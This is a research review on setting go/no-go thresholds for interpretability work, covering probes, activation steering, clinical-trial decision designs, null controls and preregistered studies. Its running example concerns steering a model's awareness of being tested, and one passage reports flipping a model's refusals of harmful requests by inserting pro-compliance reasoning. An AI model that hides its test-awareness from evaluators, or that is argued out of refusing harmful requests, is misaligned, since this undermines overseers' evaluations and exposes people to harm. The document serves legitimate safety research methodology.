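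Sentiment was a partial exception, because its best probe steered about as well as the difference between averages. Directions between these two did 27% to 56% better, but this advantage shrank or vanished when probing and steering used the same kind of text.

These results cast some doubt on the gate in the running example, which requires an AUROC of at least 0.80. In at least one of Sadeghi and Becker's six combinations of model and concept, that gate would have rejected the difference between averages, even though steering with that difference worked about as well as steering with the best probe, or better.

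Other researchers have found signals that they could read but not use to steer the model. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a direction in a Gemma model's activations showed whether a gain or loss had already been realized, and it generalized to new prompts. Steering along it did not reliably change how much risk the model took. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout classified statements as true or false without error, but small amounts of steering along the fitted direction did not change how often the model answered truthfully.

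Steering may still be possible after failures like these. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), the best steering layer depends heavily on the concept. A test at one fixed layer can therefore make steering look unreliable even when a strong intervention exists at another layer. In that case, a no-go decision based on the test would be wrong.

### When reading does predict steering

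The main evidence that success at reading does predict success at steering comes from *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026). Billa used the logit lens instead of a trained probe and measured how often it gave the correct next token at each layer. Across 24 pairs of simple concepts, such as continents or odd and even numbers, the best score over all layers predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models.

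A likely explanation is that the logit lens picks up only information that already points toward the model's output, which steering has to change, whereas a trained probe can find information in any form. In Gemma-2-2B, a flexible probe recovered most answers at layer 15 on all five of Billa's broader tasks, while the logit lens recovered none and steering had no effect.

This makes the logit lens a promising check that needs little compute, especially because scores from a small model predicted how well steering worked in larger ones. But the strong correlations depended on closely matched concepts. Across the five broader tasks, which varied in format and number of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. Billa also tested only single-token answers.

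Steering can also fail when the signal is closely aligned with the output, as it did in Phi-4. Agarwal and colleagues located the model's errors with the logit lens and built their steering direction from the output weights, so the alignment was about as good as it could be, but the wrong answer's lead was too large for steering to overturn.

Advice about which layers to steer also conflicts. Wang and colleagues recommend steering between about half and three-quarters of the way through a model. Billa found that steering Gemma-2-2B had no effect at the middle layer but worked at layer 22 of 26. The findings may differ because Wang and colleagues scored the tone of whole passages, while Billa looked only at the next word.

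Language is one property that researchers can both read and steer. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding one direction reliably changed the language that several model families wrote in. Even so, the best layers depended on the model, the pair of languages, and which of the two the model was switching to.

### Comparing steering with simpler methods

A team whose steering method works still has to check whether a simpler one works better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a range of methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. One was the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Another language model gave each steered answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluent English. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three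 grades, so a method can't make up for gibberish by mentioning the concept often.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
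| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe nearly matched the best method at detection but was close to the bottom at steering. When Wu and colleagues chose sparse autoencoder features by how well they detected each concept, detection improved greatly but steering got slightly worse.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because it relied on automatically generated feature labels. They matched features to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Sparse autoencoders then came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but still trailed prompting.

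The pipeline also included a filter for features likely to affect the output, but removing it made little difference. Features chosen only because they matched the tags steered surprisingly well, so in this setting reading was a decent guide to steering. But the comparison with LoRA is rough, and prompting also scored higher on the new labels than on the old, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. Even so, a team that abandoned sparse autoencoders because of AxBench would have done so partly because of poor labels.

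### What should the team require before it commits to steering?

A team that passes a reading gate should run a small steering pilot, with its own gate, before starting thousands of runs. Thirty cases would be enough to catch a failure like Phi-4's, since a flip rate of 4% would produce about one flip and a rate of 35% would produce about ten. The team should also steer with a random direction of equal size, and steer cases where the model already behaves correctly. Without those cases, it would miss the kind of damage seen in Llama.

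The pilot should test more than the layer and direction that work best for reading. The team could register a range of layers, include a few combinations of neighboring layers, and try the difference between averages along with any trained probe. Each addition makes a chance result more likely, as with the 480 combinations of layer, strength and metric, so the team should search on discovery data and test only the winning setup on held-out cases. This takes more work than trying a single layer, but it makes a false stop much less likely.

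The reading threshold could be lower than 0.80 if the team uses it only to decide whether to run a pilot, because a false go would then waste little effort. The team can record margins at the same time, since that requires only running the model normally. A large margin would help the team interpret a failure and decide whether to try a higher dose, but it isn't a reason to skip the pilot.

The pilot should also include the simplest method that could do the same job. For the test-awareness team, that is a sentence in the prompt saying that the model is talking to a real user. If the sentence works as well as steering, the team may not need to steer. But the model could treat the sentence as another sign of a test, whereas steering leaves the prompt unchanged, so equal results on one measure might not be enough to choose between them.

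The outputs rarely mention a test to begin with, so the team also has to choose cases where a drop in mentions would be visible. It could run its pilot on prompts that openly announce a test, if the model mentions the test often enough in its answers to them.

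## How can a threshold be chosen before the data exist?

The team has to set a pass mark for the steering pilot without any pilot data. But it has some idea of how bad each kind of mistake would be, and from that it can work out how sure it needs to be before going ahead.

### Start from the costs of error

Let p be the probability that the method works, given everything the team knows when it reaches the gate. Let L_go be the loss from a false go and L_stop the loss from a false stop. If the team advances, its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_go. If it stops, its expected loss is p × L_stop. Advancing is the better choice when

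(1 − p) × L_go < p × L_stop

which rearranges to

p > L_go / (L_go + L_stop)

About fifty years ago, Pauker and Kassirer worked out an equivalent rule for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease (recounted in Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024, *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*).

Suppose the pilot takes one week, and a steering method that works would save the team five weeks later. A false go wastes one week, so L_go = 1. A false stop loses the five weeks of savings but avoids the one-week pilot, so L_stop = 5 − 1 = 4. The bar is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20, so the team should run the pilot even if it thinks the method will probably fail, as long as it puts the chance of success above 20%.

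The losses are different at deployment. Suppose that releasing a model because of a tool that doesn't work would do 19 times as much harm as holding back a tool that does. The tool then needs at least a 19/(19 + 1) = 95% chance of working, so the team should hold back one with a 90% chance. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

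Elkan also warns against measuring losses from different baselines. The team would make this mistake if it counted all five weeks as the loss from a false stop, without subtracting the week the pilot takes. Here the mistake would only lower the bar from 0.20 to 0.17, but if the pilot took four weeks, it would lower the bar from 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80 to 4/(4 + 5) = 0.44. When a false go loses only the time spent on the stage, the bar is that time divided by the total time gained from a method that works.

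Most teams can't estimate their losses this precisely. Nixon and colleagues suggest starting from p and working out the smallest ratio of losses that would justify acting, which is (1 − p)/p. In their example, a healthy woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms of infection, and a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her would be at least about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They doubt that it would be, and recommend waiting. Similarly, a team that gives a method a 5% chance of working should run the pilot only if a false stop would be at least 19 times as bad as a false go. People can often judge whether such a ratio is plausible even when they can't estimate either loss.

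The losses depend on what the team would do next. Pan (2026), in *Evidence-to-Decision (E2D)*, argues that early cancer trials inform several decisions that shouldn't be treated as versions of one go/no-go choice, and that a team should begin by listing the actions it is considering. The test-awareness team would need separate thresholds for running a one-week pilot, spending months on steering and using the probe as a monitor.

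### Go, consider or stop

The threshold is a probability that the method works, but the pilot will measure something else, such as a flip rate. For this team, a flip is a case where the model normally mentions that it is being tested but stops when steered. The team has to say what flip rate would count as working.

Drug developers often use two reference values for this. The lower reference value is the smallest effect worth having, and the target value is the effect they want. Lalonde, Kowalski and colleagues (2007), in *Model‐based Drug Development*, and Frewer, Mitchell and colleagues (2016), in *Decision‐making in early clinical drug development*, used the pair to build a rule with three outcomes. Abellan, Bonnet and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation and practical aspects of quantitative decision-making in clinical drug development*, set it out as follows:

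- Go if the data give enough confidence that the true effect is above the lower reference value.
- Stop if they give enough confidence that the true effect is below the target value.
- Consider if they do neither.

If the data do both, because the estimate is precise and falls between the two values, the original rule is to stop.

The required confidence depends on the error rates the team will accept. *Decision Making in Early Clinical Development* (Frewer, 2018) reports that at the drug company AstraZeneca, a drug that only just reaches the lower reference value typically has a 20% chance of a go, and one that only just reaches the target has a 10% chance of a stop. Abellan and colleagues note that a company might accept fewer false gos when the next stage is expensive, which the loss rule also implies.

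Thömmes, Sailer and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness and use of quantitative decision-making methods in pharmaceutical development*, describe how Frewer and colleagues applied the rule to a cancer trial. Patients on the existing treatment typically went 10 months before their disease got worse or they died. The target was 14.6 months and the lower reference value was 12. As hazard ratios, which compare how fast patients reach that point with and without the new drug, these are 0.68 and 0.83, and lower is better. The rule was to go if the trial measured a ratio below 0.72, stop at 0.86 or above, and otherwise consider. Frewer's slides give the chance of each decision in an example with the same reference values:

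| True effect of the drug | Go | Consider | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the target (0.68) | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| At the lower reference value (0.83) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| None (1.00) | 2% | 9% | 89% |

The pass marks differ from the reference values because the reference values describe the true effect, while the pass marks apply to a noisy estimate of it. A measured ratio of 0.80 is better than the lower reference value of 0.83, but the true ratio could easily be worse than 0.83, so the result isn't a go. Setting the pass mark at the target would also be a mistake, because a drug exactly as good as the target would then fail about half the time.

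A consider zone lets researchers run smaller studies. To distinguish a true rate of 20% from one of 35%, a study needs 48 patients without a consider zone, according to Frewer's tables, but only 25 with one if the company accepts about a 30% chance that the result will fall in it. Thömmes and colleagues note that a consider zone also leads to fewer clear decisions and a greater risk of eventually making the wrong one. Frewer treats a 30% or greater chance of an unclear result as unacceptable.

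A team can easily change its criteria after seeing a result in the consider zone. Abellan and colleagues suggest stating in advance what further evidence would decide such cases and how. In slides, Frewer proposes a secondary outcome as the tiebreaker, but adds that a company might view borderline drugs differently if it had few others progressing. That may be a sensible way to manage a budget, but an interpretability team with only one promising method would then treat every borderline result as a go, so it should name its tiebreaker in the plan.

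Neither reference value requires pilot data. Thömmes and colleagues mention that the lower value can come from a competitor with a mild effect. For the steering team, the competitor is a sentence in the prompt saying that the user is real. If that sentence flips 20% of cases, steering that also flips 20% is of little interest.

Researchers can base the target on the next stage. Abellan and colleagues describe a version of the rule in which researchers first define success in the large final trial. After the smaller trial, they go if the predicted chance of that success is above 70% and stop if it is below 30%. This requires at least a rough design for the final trial before the smaller one begins. The steering team would likewise sketch its full study first. Suppose the team finds that the study would be worth running only if steering flipped about 40% of cases.

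### A two-stage pilot

The team can also save effort by checking its results partway through. Simon (1989), in *Optimal Two-Stage Designs for Phase II Clinical Trials*, worked out how to do this for trials that count how many patients' tumors shrink. The researchers choose a rate that would be uninteresting, a rate worth pursuing, and the error rates they will tolerate. For rates of 20% and 40%, with at most a 5% chance of a false go and a 20% chance of a false stop, Simon's design applied to steering would be:

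1. Steer 13 cases. If 3 or fewer flip, stop.
2. Otherwise, steer 30 more. Advance if at least 13 of the 43 flip.

If the true flip rate is q, the chance of stopping early is the chance of 0, 1, 2 or 3 flips in 13 cases:

Σ (k = 0 to 3) C(13, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)¹³⁻ᵏ

where C(13, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 13. At q = 0.20 this is 0.055 + 0.179 + 0.268 + 0.246 ≈ 0.75, and at q = 0.40 it is about 0.17. The expected number of cases is 13 + (1 − 0.747) × 30 ≈ 20.6 for the uninteresting method and about 37.9 for the good one. Three times out of four, the team would find out that a poor method is poor after only 13 cases.

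The early check also causes most of the false stops. A method with a true rate of 40% has a 20% chance of failing overall, including a 17% chance of failing the check after the first 13 cases. Kim and Schell (2019) say in *Modified Simon's minimax and optimal two-stage designs* that this early risk often seems undesirably high.

Simon accepted it for an ethical reason, since the design minimizes the expected number of patients who receive a drug that does little for them. Prompts don't need that protection, so a steering team has more freedom to choose among designs. The table compares this design with two others from Simon's paper. The minimax design minimizes the largest possible sample.

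| Design (maximum false go, false stop) | Stop early if | Otherwise, advance if | Early stop at 20% / 40% | Expected cases at 20% / 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal (5%, 20%) | 3 or fewer of 13 flip | 13 or more of 43 flip | 75% / 17% | 20.6 / 37.9 |
| Minimax (5%, 20%) | 4 or fewer of 18 flip | 11 or more of 33 flip | 50% / 9% | 22.3 / 31.6 |
| Optimal (10%, 10%) | 3 or fewer of 17 flip | 11 or more of 37 flip | 55% / 5% | 26.0 / 36.1 |

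The minimax design is probably the better choice for most steering pilots. On average, it needs about two more cases than the first design when the method is poor and six fewer when it is good. Its overall chance of a false stop is still about 20%, so a team that is more worried about false stops would be better served by the last design. A 5% chance of a false go and a 20% chance of a false stop suit a gate that leads to thousands of steering runs, but the two rates should be reversed if a false stop does four times as much harm as a false go.

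These designs control the error rates only at the two chosen flip rates. Under the first design, by Simon's formula, a method with a true flip rate of 30% would stop early 42% of the time and pass the whole pilot 41% of the time. If a 30% method would still be useful, the team needs more cases or a consider zone.

The pass mark has to be a whole number, which can have odd effects in small samples. In one of Frewer's examples, a drug performing at its target has an 86% chance of a go with 23 patients but only 75% with 24. The extra patient raises the pass mark by one, which also cuts the chance of a false go from 19% to 9%. A team should therefore calculate the exact chances for its planned sample.

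The arithmetic also assumes that the cases are independent. Thirteen prompts written from three templates may provide little more evidence than three prompts would. Simon warns that the first few patients in a trial may not be typical of the rest. A hospital can't shuffle the order in which its patients arrive, but a steering team can largely avoid this problem by shuffling its cases.

How sure should the team be after a pass? That depends on how likely the method was to work in the first place. In the sign-error study of five models, steering flipped 40% or more of the held-out errors in five of the ten combinations of model and task, so the team might start from even odds. If every method had a true rate of either 20% or 40%, a pass under the first design would raise the probability that the method works to

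(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.94

and a failure would lower it to about 0.17. If only one candidate in ten were any good, the same pass would raise the probability to just 0.64. A team that is searching through many unpromising directions should therefore ask for more evidence than a single pass. Even 0.94 falls short of the 0.95 bar for deployment, and the pilot tests something easier than deployment, where rare events and false alarms also matter.

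### How gates compound

Suppose that a sound method has a 90% chance of passing each of five gates, and that the gates are independent. Its chance of passing all five is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Together, the five gates would reject about four in ten of the program's sound methods, even though no single gate seems harsh. For 90% of sound methods to get through all five, each gate would need to pass a sound method about 98% of the time. If each gate passed a sound method 80% of the time, as in Simon's first design, only a third would get through.

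The gates stop bad methods very effectively. A method with a 20% chance of passing each gate would pass all five about once in 3,000 attempts. Five strict gates may guard against false gos far more than a program needs, and cause more false stops as a result.

When gates share data, their combined chance of wrongly stopping a project is lower than if they were independent. In Frewer's cancer example, the company considers adding an early check with a 10% chance of stopping a drug that performs at the target. The final analysis already has a 10% chance of stopping such a drug. If the two were independent, the total chance would be 19%, but it is 15.2% because the final analysis includes the early data. The check would save money by catching 69% of ineffective drugs early, but it would raise the share stopped by the end only from 88.6% to 90.6%.

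A failure branch that allows one retry on fresh data would also help. It would raise a sound method's chance of passing each gate from 90% to 99%, and its chance of passing all five to 95%. But it would raise a bad method's chance of passing each gate from 5% to almost 10%. The team could also decide how many sound methods it is willing to lose over the whole program, then divide that loss among the gates instead of giving each one a conventional error rate. Most of the loss would go to the gates before the most expensive stages.

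### Broken instruments

Choosing a threshold in advance assumes that the measurement works. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six failures from a research program on how four open models come to refuse requests. Each failure produced a plausible number, and several of those numbers could have passed a gate.

One part of the program tested whether the direction behind refusals is related to directions that represent moral content, by measuring how much of it lies inside the three-dimensional space that the moral directions span. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson held out known moral directions, which should have scored high, and measured them in the same way. At the last token before the model OLMo-3 begins its answer, they scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the null comparison of 0.557, the 95th percentile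 for random directions. The measurement couldn't distinguish moral directions from random ones at that token, so a low score for refusal would not have been evidence that refusal is unrelated to moral content.

The cause was that activations at that token vary in only a few ways. The participation ratio estimates how many:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here each λ is the variance along one independent axis. PR equals n when the variance is spread evenly over n axes, and is close to 1 when a single axis dominates. At this token PR was 14.7, compared with 40 or more at tokens in the request. In a space with so few dimensions, even a random direction falls partly inside any three-dimensional subspace, with a typical score of about √(3/14.7) ≈ 0.45.

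Reblitz-Richardson now records the participation ratio before running this kind of test, but the ratio isn't enough by itself. In another model, it would have flagged a token where the positive control beat the random comparison, 0.53 to 0.48. Whether a measurement is valid should therefore depend on the positive control.

A null comparison can also set a threshold that almost nothing could pass. In Qwen2.5-7B, one activation dimension accounts for 59% of the total variance. Random directions drawn to match the model's activations nearly all pointed along that dimension, so they were almost identical to each other. The 95th percentile of their similarity was 0.995 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.26 in OLMo-3. A team using 0.995 as its threshold might have concluded that no real relationship existed.

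The main fix was to rescale every dimension to the same variance. Reblitz-Richardson confirmed that rescaling didn't change the verdict on OLMo-3, which didn't have the problem. In one test, however, two reasonable fixes gave opposite results. After rescaling, the refusal direction scored 0.20 against 0.10 for the controls. With the dominant dimensions removed instead, it scored 0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that neither fix could make the measurement usable at that position. A team that chose its fix after seeing both results could have picked the verdict it preferred.

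The gate in the running example could fail in a similar way. It requires the probe to beat the best null comparison by 0.15. If a classifier that used only prompt length had an AUROC of 0.90, the probe would need 1.05, which is above the maximum of 1. The plan should set the highest null score the team will accept. If a null comparison scores higher than that, the team should replace the test prompts instead of rejecting the probe.

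The measured behavior can also have no room to change. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between paired requests to Llama-3.1-8B, and the effect on refusal varied erratically in size and direction, which made the swap look faulty. But the same swap changed the model's moral judgments consistently, which showed that it worked. Llama already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests, so its refusal score had little room to change. A calculation from saved data showed that no feasible number of extra cases would help, so the program avoided a pointless run. The test-awareness team has the same problem near zero when its outputs hardly ever mention a test.

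A ceiling effect nearly led to a wrong conclusion about another model, GPT-OSS-20B. The researcher inserted reasoning that argued for complying with harmful requests, and none of seven refusals flipped. This looked like evidence that the model's decision was fixed before it started to reason. But zero out of seven is consistent with a true rate as high as about 43%, and the model refused these requests most firmly. When the researcher used a graded series of arguments, the strongest flipped six of ten refusals, and five of ten when the test was repeated. A rule that ended the work after the first seven cases would have stopped it wrongly.

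In a fourth case, the program had a threshold, but it set only a minimum. Reblitz-Richardson had split the model's activity along the refusal direction into contributions from its parts. The ratio of their sum to the actual total should be 1.0, and the gate required at least 0.90. The ratio was 3.05, so the gate passed even though the sum was about three times the actual total. The calculation had skipped a step that OLMo-3 uses to rescale each part's output. After the correction, the ratio was 0.9999, and the gate now requires a value between 0.90 and 1.10.

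The evidence comes from one program, and each failure appeared in only one or two of the four models. Reblitz-Richardson also points out that the paper can report only the failures that someone caught. One error survived into an earlier published paper, which said that late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones. Correcting for the scale of the activations reduced the ratio to about 2. A fresh rereading of the results exposed the error, not the program's list of checks. The list is worth using, but it also helps to have a colleague who hasn't worked on the project check the numbers.

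### Explanations found in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of places checked. Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has a similar problem. Researchers have applied probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and have still found plausible explanations.

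Their remedy is a null comparison that covers the whole analysis. The researchers randomize the network's weights, run exactly the same method on it, and repeat this B times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 ≈ 0.048, which is just low enough to pass a 5% threshold. With 10, it is about 0.09, so no method could pass.

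Méloux and colleagues tried this on BERT, an older language model, with probes that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing but not significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of the model. So their high accuracy isn't evidence that BERT's training helped them. BERT's activations can still contain information about sentiment, because even a network with random weights turns different words into different activations, and a probe can probably learn which words go with good reviews.

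Other probes passed. Probes on BERT's middle layers labeled parts of speech better than probes on the random networks, though this margin was much smaller than their margin over simple guessing. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, probes on the final layers predicted where places are on a map significantly better than probes on versions that kept the trained word representations but had random layers after them.

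The choice of null comparison depends on the claim. If the test-awareness team says that its model registers tests, the probe should do better on that model than on randomized copies of it. Otherwise the probe may only be picking up differences in wording that it could detect in any network. A team that only wants to sort test prompts from real ones might not care where the signal comes from. Méloux and colleagues stress that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, so beating a random network doesn't establish that an explanation is the right one.

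These comparisons often take little compute because the researchers don't need to retrain anything. For large models, they can randomize part of the network or rotate the activations at one layer. Even a small team can include a positive control and a few null comparisons in its plan.

The plan should also say what happens if a control fails. A failed control means the team hasn't measured anything yet, so the result is neither a go nor a stop. The team should repair the instrument and run the test again on fresh data. Because a broken instrument is also a convenient excuse for a disappointing score, the team should run the controls before looking at the main result and apply them just as strictly when the result is good.

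## What happened in interpretability studies run under frozen gates?

Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, tested reading, localization and steering on one small language model, and fixed the gate for each step before collecting the data that would decide whether the step passed. The model has 25.7 million parameters, and the smallest model in the sign-error study has over 500 times as many.

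It answers questions about made-up worlds. Given a prompt with observations of two quantities, X and Y, it has to predict what Y would be if someone set X to a given value. In confounded worlds, a third factor influences both quantities, so the observations are misleading. Similarly, if doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the people who take it may die more often even though it helps them.

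Xun had found that the model's answers followed the misleading correlation in these worlds, although a probe could read the causal structure from its activations. The new study tested whether an intervention could make that information affect the answers.

### Writing the claims before the results

Before each experiment, Xun wrote a file with the thresholds, test cases, random seeds and statistics. The file also stated the exact claim the paper would make for each possible outcome, and what would follow if each gate failed. Xun then computed the file's hash, a short string of characters that changes if the file does, and entered it in a log that allows additions but no edits. Readers who have the file can check it for changes by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the logged one.

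Fixing the thresholds makes it hard to change the criteria for success after seeing the results, but a team can still report a missed threshold accurately and call the result "promising partial control". Writing the claims in advance prevents this, because the author must choose the wording before knowing the result.

### Three failed gates, then a pass

| Stage | What the gate required | Result | Verdict |
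|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | At least 25 of 50 worlds measurable | 11 | Fail |
| Reading | Similarity of at least 0.7 between activations for two kinds of evidence | 0.061 to 0.068 | Fail |
| Reading | A detector that still works on unfamiliar kinds of world | Worst AUROC 0.366 | Fail |
| Localization | At least half of the effect restored at the best site, and an advantage over controls | 89% restored, with a clear advantage | Pass |
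| Steering with a detector | Remaining bias of at most 0.08 | 0.382 | Fail |
| Steering without a detector | Remaining bias of at most 0.08 | 0.264 | Fail |

The first gate depended on a measure called the release rate. Erasing the observations from the model's activations can change its answers, and the release rate is the share of that change that an intervention reproduces:

R = (S_intervention − S_normal) / (S_erased − S_normal)

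Each S is a slope that measures how much the model's answer for Y changes per unit of X. If erasing the observations moves the slope from 0.20 to 0.60 and an intervention moves it to 0.56, R is 0.9. If erasing them barely changes the slope, the denominator is close to zero and R is mostly noise. Xun therefore counted a world as measurable only if the slope changed by at least 0.05. Only 11 of the 50 worlds qualified, so this failure reflects the measurement more than the model.

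The second gate's threshold of 0.7 looks too high. Activations for worlds of the same family had an average similarity of only 0.431, so a typical matching pair would have missed it. But the actual scores were below 0.07, and would probably have missed a more reasonable threshold too.

For the third gate, a flexible probe told families of worlds apart with an AUROC of 0.962. When Xun tested it on a family it hadn't seen in training, the score fell as low as 0.366, which is worse than guessing. On an outside benchmark of causal questions, it scored between 0.022 and 0.292, so it ranked most pairs backward.

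To localize the effect, Xun then copied activations into each confounded world from a counterpart in which the model's causal behavior was not suppressed. Copying them at the tokens that carry the observations, in layers 2 and 3, restored an average of 89% of the effect. The advantage over control transplants was 0.56 in those layers and 0.85 in layers 3 to 5, with both intervals well above zero.

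This pass covers a narrow set of cases. Xun screened 608 worlds and found 48 (7.9%) eligible, just above the registered minimum of 40. The transplant also needs activations from a counterpart in which the problem is already solved, and a deployed tool wouldn't have those.

### A detector that never fired

A usable tool has to determine automatically when to steer. Xun trained a detector to recognize the worlds where the model needed help and added a steering direction whenever the detector fired.

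To score the result, Xun fitted a line through the test worlds:

model's slope = a × true causal effect + b

A perfect model would have a = 1 and b = 0. A large b means a constant pull toward the misleading answer. The gate required b to be at most 0.08, but the measured value was 0.382.

The detector fired on none of the 2,400 generations from worlds where the model needed help, so the steered model was identical to the original there. It fired on about 7% of generations from ordinary worlds, where the limit was 2% and steering could only do harm.

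Two of the five criteria passed anyway, one of them because a tool that does nothing will pass any gate that only checks for harm. That criterion limited how much change was allowed, and the change was exactly zero because no steering had taken place.

None of the five criteria required the detector to fire. Xun recorded how often it fired on these worlds, but at first logged the result as steering that disturbed the model without helping. The records of individual generations showed that this was wrong, and Xun added a correction to the same log. A steering gate needs to check that the detector fired before concluding that steering doesn't work, just as doctors running a drug trial check that the patients took the drug.

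Xun describes the detector's calibration results as perfect, but the calibration set had only nine worlds that needed help, and the detector caught half of those it was tested on. Requiring a minimum catch rate on a larger calibration set might have exposed the problem before the final test.

It was still unclear whether the steering direction would have worked if the detector had fired. Xun registered an amendment that removed the detector and steered every case, at half strength and at full strength, with a direction computed separately for each prompt. The threshold stayed at 0.08. The amendment also listed the possible verdicts. If steering met the threshold, the verdict would be that only the detector had been at fault. If it clearly missed, Xun would report that this kind of steering was insufficient and would not run the follow-up experiment, B7. Other verdicts covered intermediate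 results and data too weak to interpret.

The bias b fell from 0.382 to 0.311 at half strength and 0.264 at full strength, still more than three times the threshold. The model's responsiveness to the true causal effect, a, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.57. Computing a direction for each prompt gave almost the same results as using one fixed direction. Xun published the claim written for this outcome and didn't run B7.

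The claim that linear steering at this site is "bounded as a whole" was too broad, because the study tested only two strengths and b was still falling at the higher one. More strength might not have helped, since the gains were shrinking and a was getting worse. But in the sign-error study, a much stronger dose flipped some of Phi-4's errors after the standard dose had mostly failed. An author can still overstate a claim when writing it in advance, even though doing so prevents the author from inflating it later. A safer template would have named the strengths to be tested.

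### Is a failed gate that redirects a program a no-go?

Xun's program failed three gates in a row, and each failure ruled something out. After the third, Xun gave up on using a probe's output to release the behavior but continued the program by intervening directly on the activations.

A program with unlimited redirects can never fail, and each new route is another chance to pass by luck. Writing the failure branch in advance stops the team from choosing whichever branch suits the result, but it solves neither problem.

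So a redirect should count as a no-go only if the program can still end. The program in Xun's study could end because the last failure branch canceled B7 and kept the same threshold for the final attempt. The test-awareness team's failure branch sets a similar limit by allowing only one more month of work.

Redirects can also narrow a claim without anyone lowering a threshold. After the first gate failed because most worlds weren't measurable, the localization stage used a small group of eligible ones. Xun reports the 7.9%, but a reader who saw only "pass" would assume that the finding covered far more cases. A failure branch should therefore specify both the next stage and the cases it will cover.

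The experiments from localization onward took 4.22 GPU-hours on a single consumer graphics card, so canceling one more probably saved little compute time. The greater benefit was ending the search for a version of the method that would pass.

### An experiment that its own gate canceled

In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) asked whether a steering strength tuned in ordinary chat has the same effect when the model works as an agent, calling tools over several turns. For each model, Pinto found the strength at which steering reaches half its full effect. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was 4.8 in chat and 5.9 as an agent; for Qwen2.5-7B, it was 33 in chat and 21 as an agent.

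Pinto registered an experiment to test whether the format of the agent's instructions causes this shift. It would have changed the format while keeping the task information the same, at a cost of about $205. A preliminary gate tested whether the planned readout could rank the proposed rewrites. This test was free because the model only had to process prompts, not write answers. The readout couldn't rank the rewrites in any of the six combinations of model family and readout setting, so the experiment never ran.

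Pinto had the money and statistical power to run the experiment. Pinto could also have got around the gate by counting only the first readout setting, which would have allowed part of the experiment to go ahead on two model families. Pinto refused because this would have meant choosing the setting after seeing which one passed. The paper also reports four possible repairs to the gate's reference data, none of which Pinto adopted.

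Because the experiment was canceled, nobody learned whether the format causes the shift. The gate still helped explain what was wrong. Pinto had included a placebo rewrite with no real content, which showed for each of the six combinations whether the reference data were inadequate or the rewrite had lost information.

Another of Pinto's gates seems to have been needlessly strict. To test whether reusing stored computations between turns affects the results, Pinto generated 7,400 runs with reuse and 7,400 without. The gate required both sets to cover the same test items, but one covered 199 and the other 200. Pinto followed the rule and left the main questions unscored. Allowing a comparison on the shared items would probably have lost very little.

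### Testing the code behind a gate

The code that applies a gate can differ from the gate written in the plan. Pinto's plan required steering to change a model's behavior in chat by at least 25 percentage points and to beat random directions of equal size. The code checked only the first condition, which left the gate without a null comparison. Pinto later applied the second condition and found that it would have removed one of the eight combinations of model and behavior, but none of those that showed a clear shift, so the mistake had little effect.

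Pinto then checked whether the code could produce every outcome named in the plans. If a plan lists "supported" and "refuted" as possible outcomes but the code can't output "refuted", the study can't refute the hypothesis, even though the plan appears to allow it.

The search covered 299 registered rules. In studies that had already finished, it found 12 outcomes that no code could produce. Eight had an acceptable explanation, such as belonging to a later stage that an earlier failure had canceled. The other four were the two possible outcomes of each of two rules, so nobody had written code to score those rules. Pinto wrote it afterward, and both predictions were correct, but they are weak evidence because the data were already known by then.

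An early version of the search tool matched text so loosely that it reported no missing outcomes when 40 were missing. Pinto made the matching stricter and confirmed that the tool could still find all 170 outcomes the code was known to have produced. Even the corrected tool shows only that an outcome's name appears in the code, not that the program would ever reach that line.

In another case, a check on a figure's caption read the wrong file. Pinto tested such checks by planting an error to see if the check caught it, but the planted error was in the same wrong file, so the test passed. A reviewer looking for faults found the problem.

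Much of this is avoidable if a team runs its gate on invented results before the real ones arrive. The test-awareness team's gate requires an AUROC of at least 0.80 and a lead of 0.15 over the best null comparison. The team could enter three made-up results:

- A probe at 0.85 and a null comparison at 0.60, which should pass.
- A probe at 0.75 and a null comparison at 0.55, which should fail.
- A probe at 0.85 and a null comparison at 0.78, which should fail.

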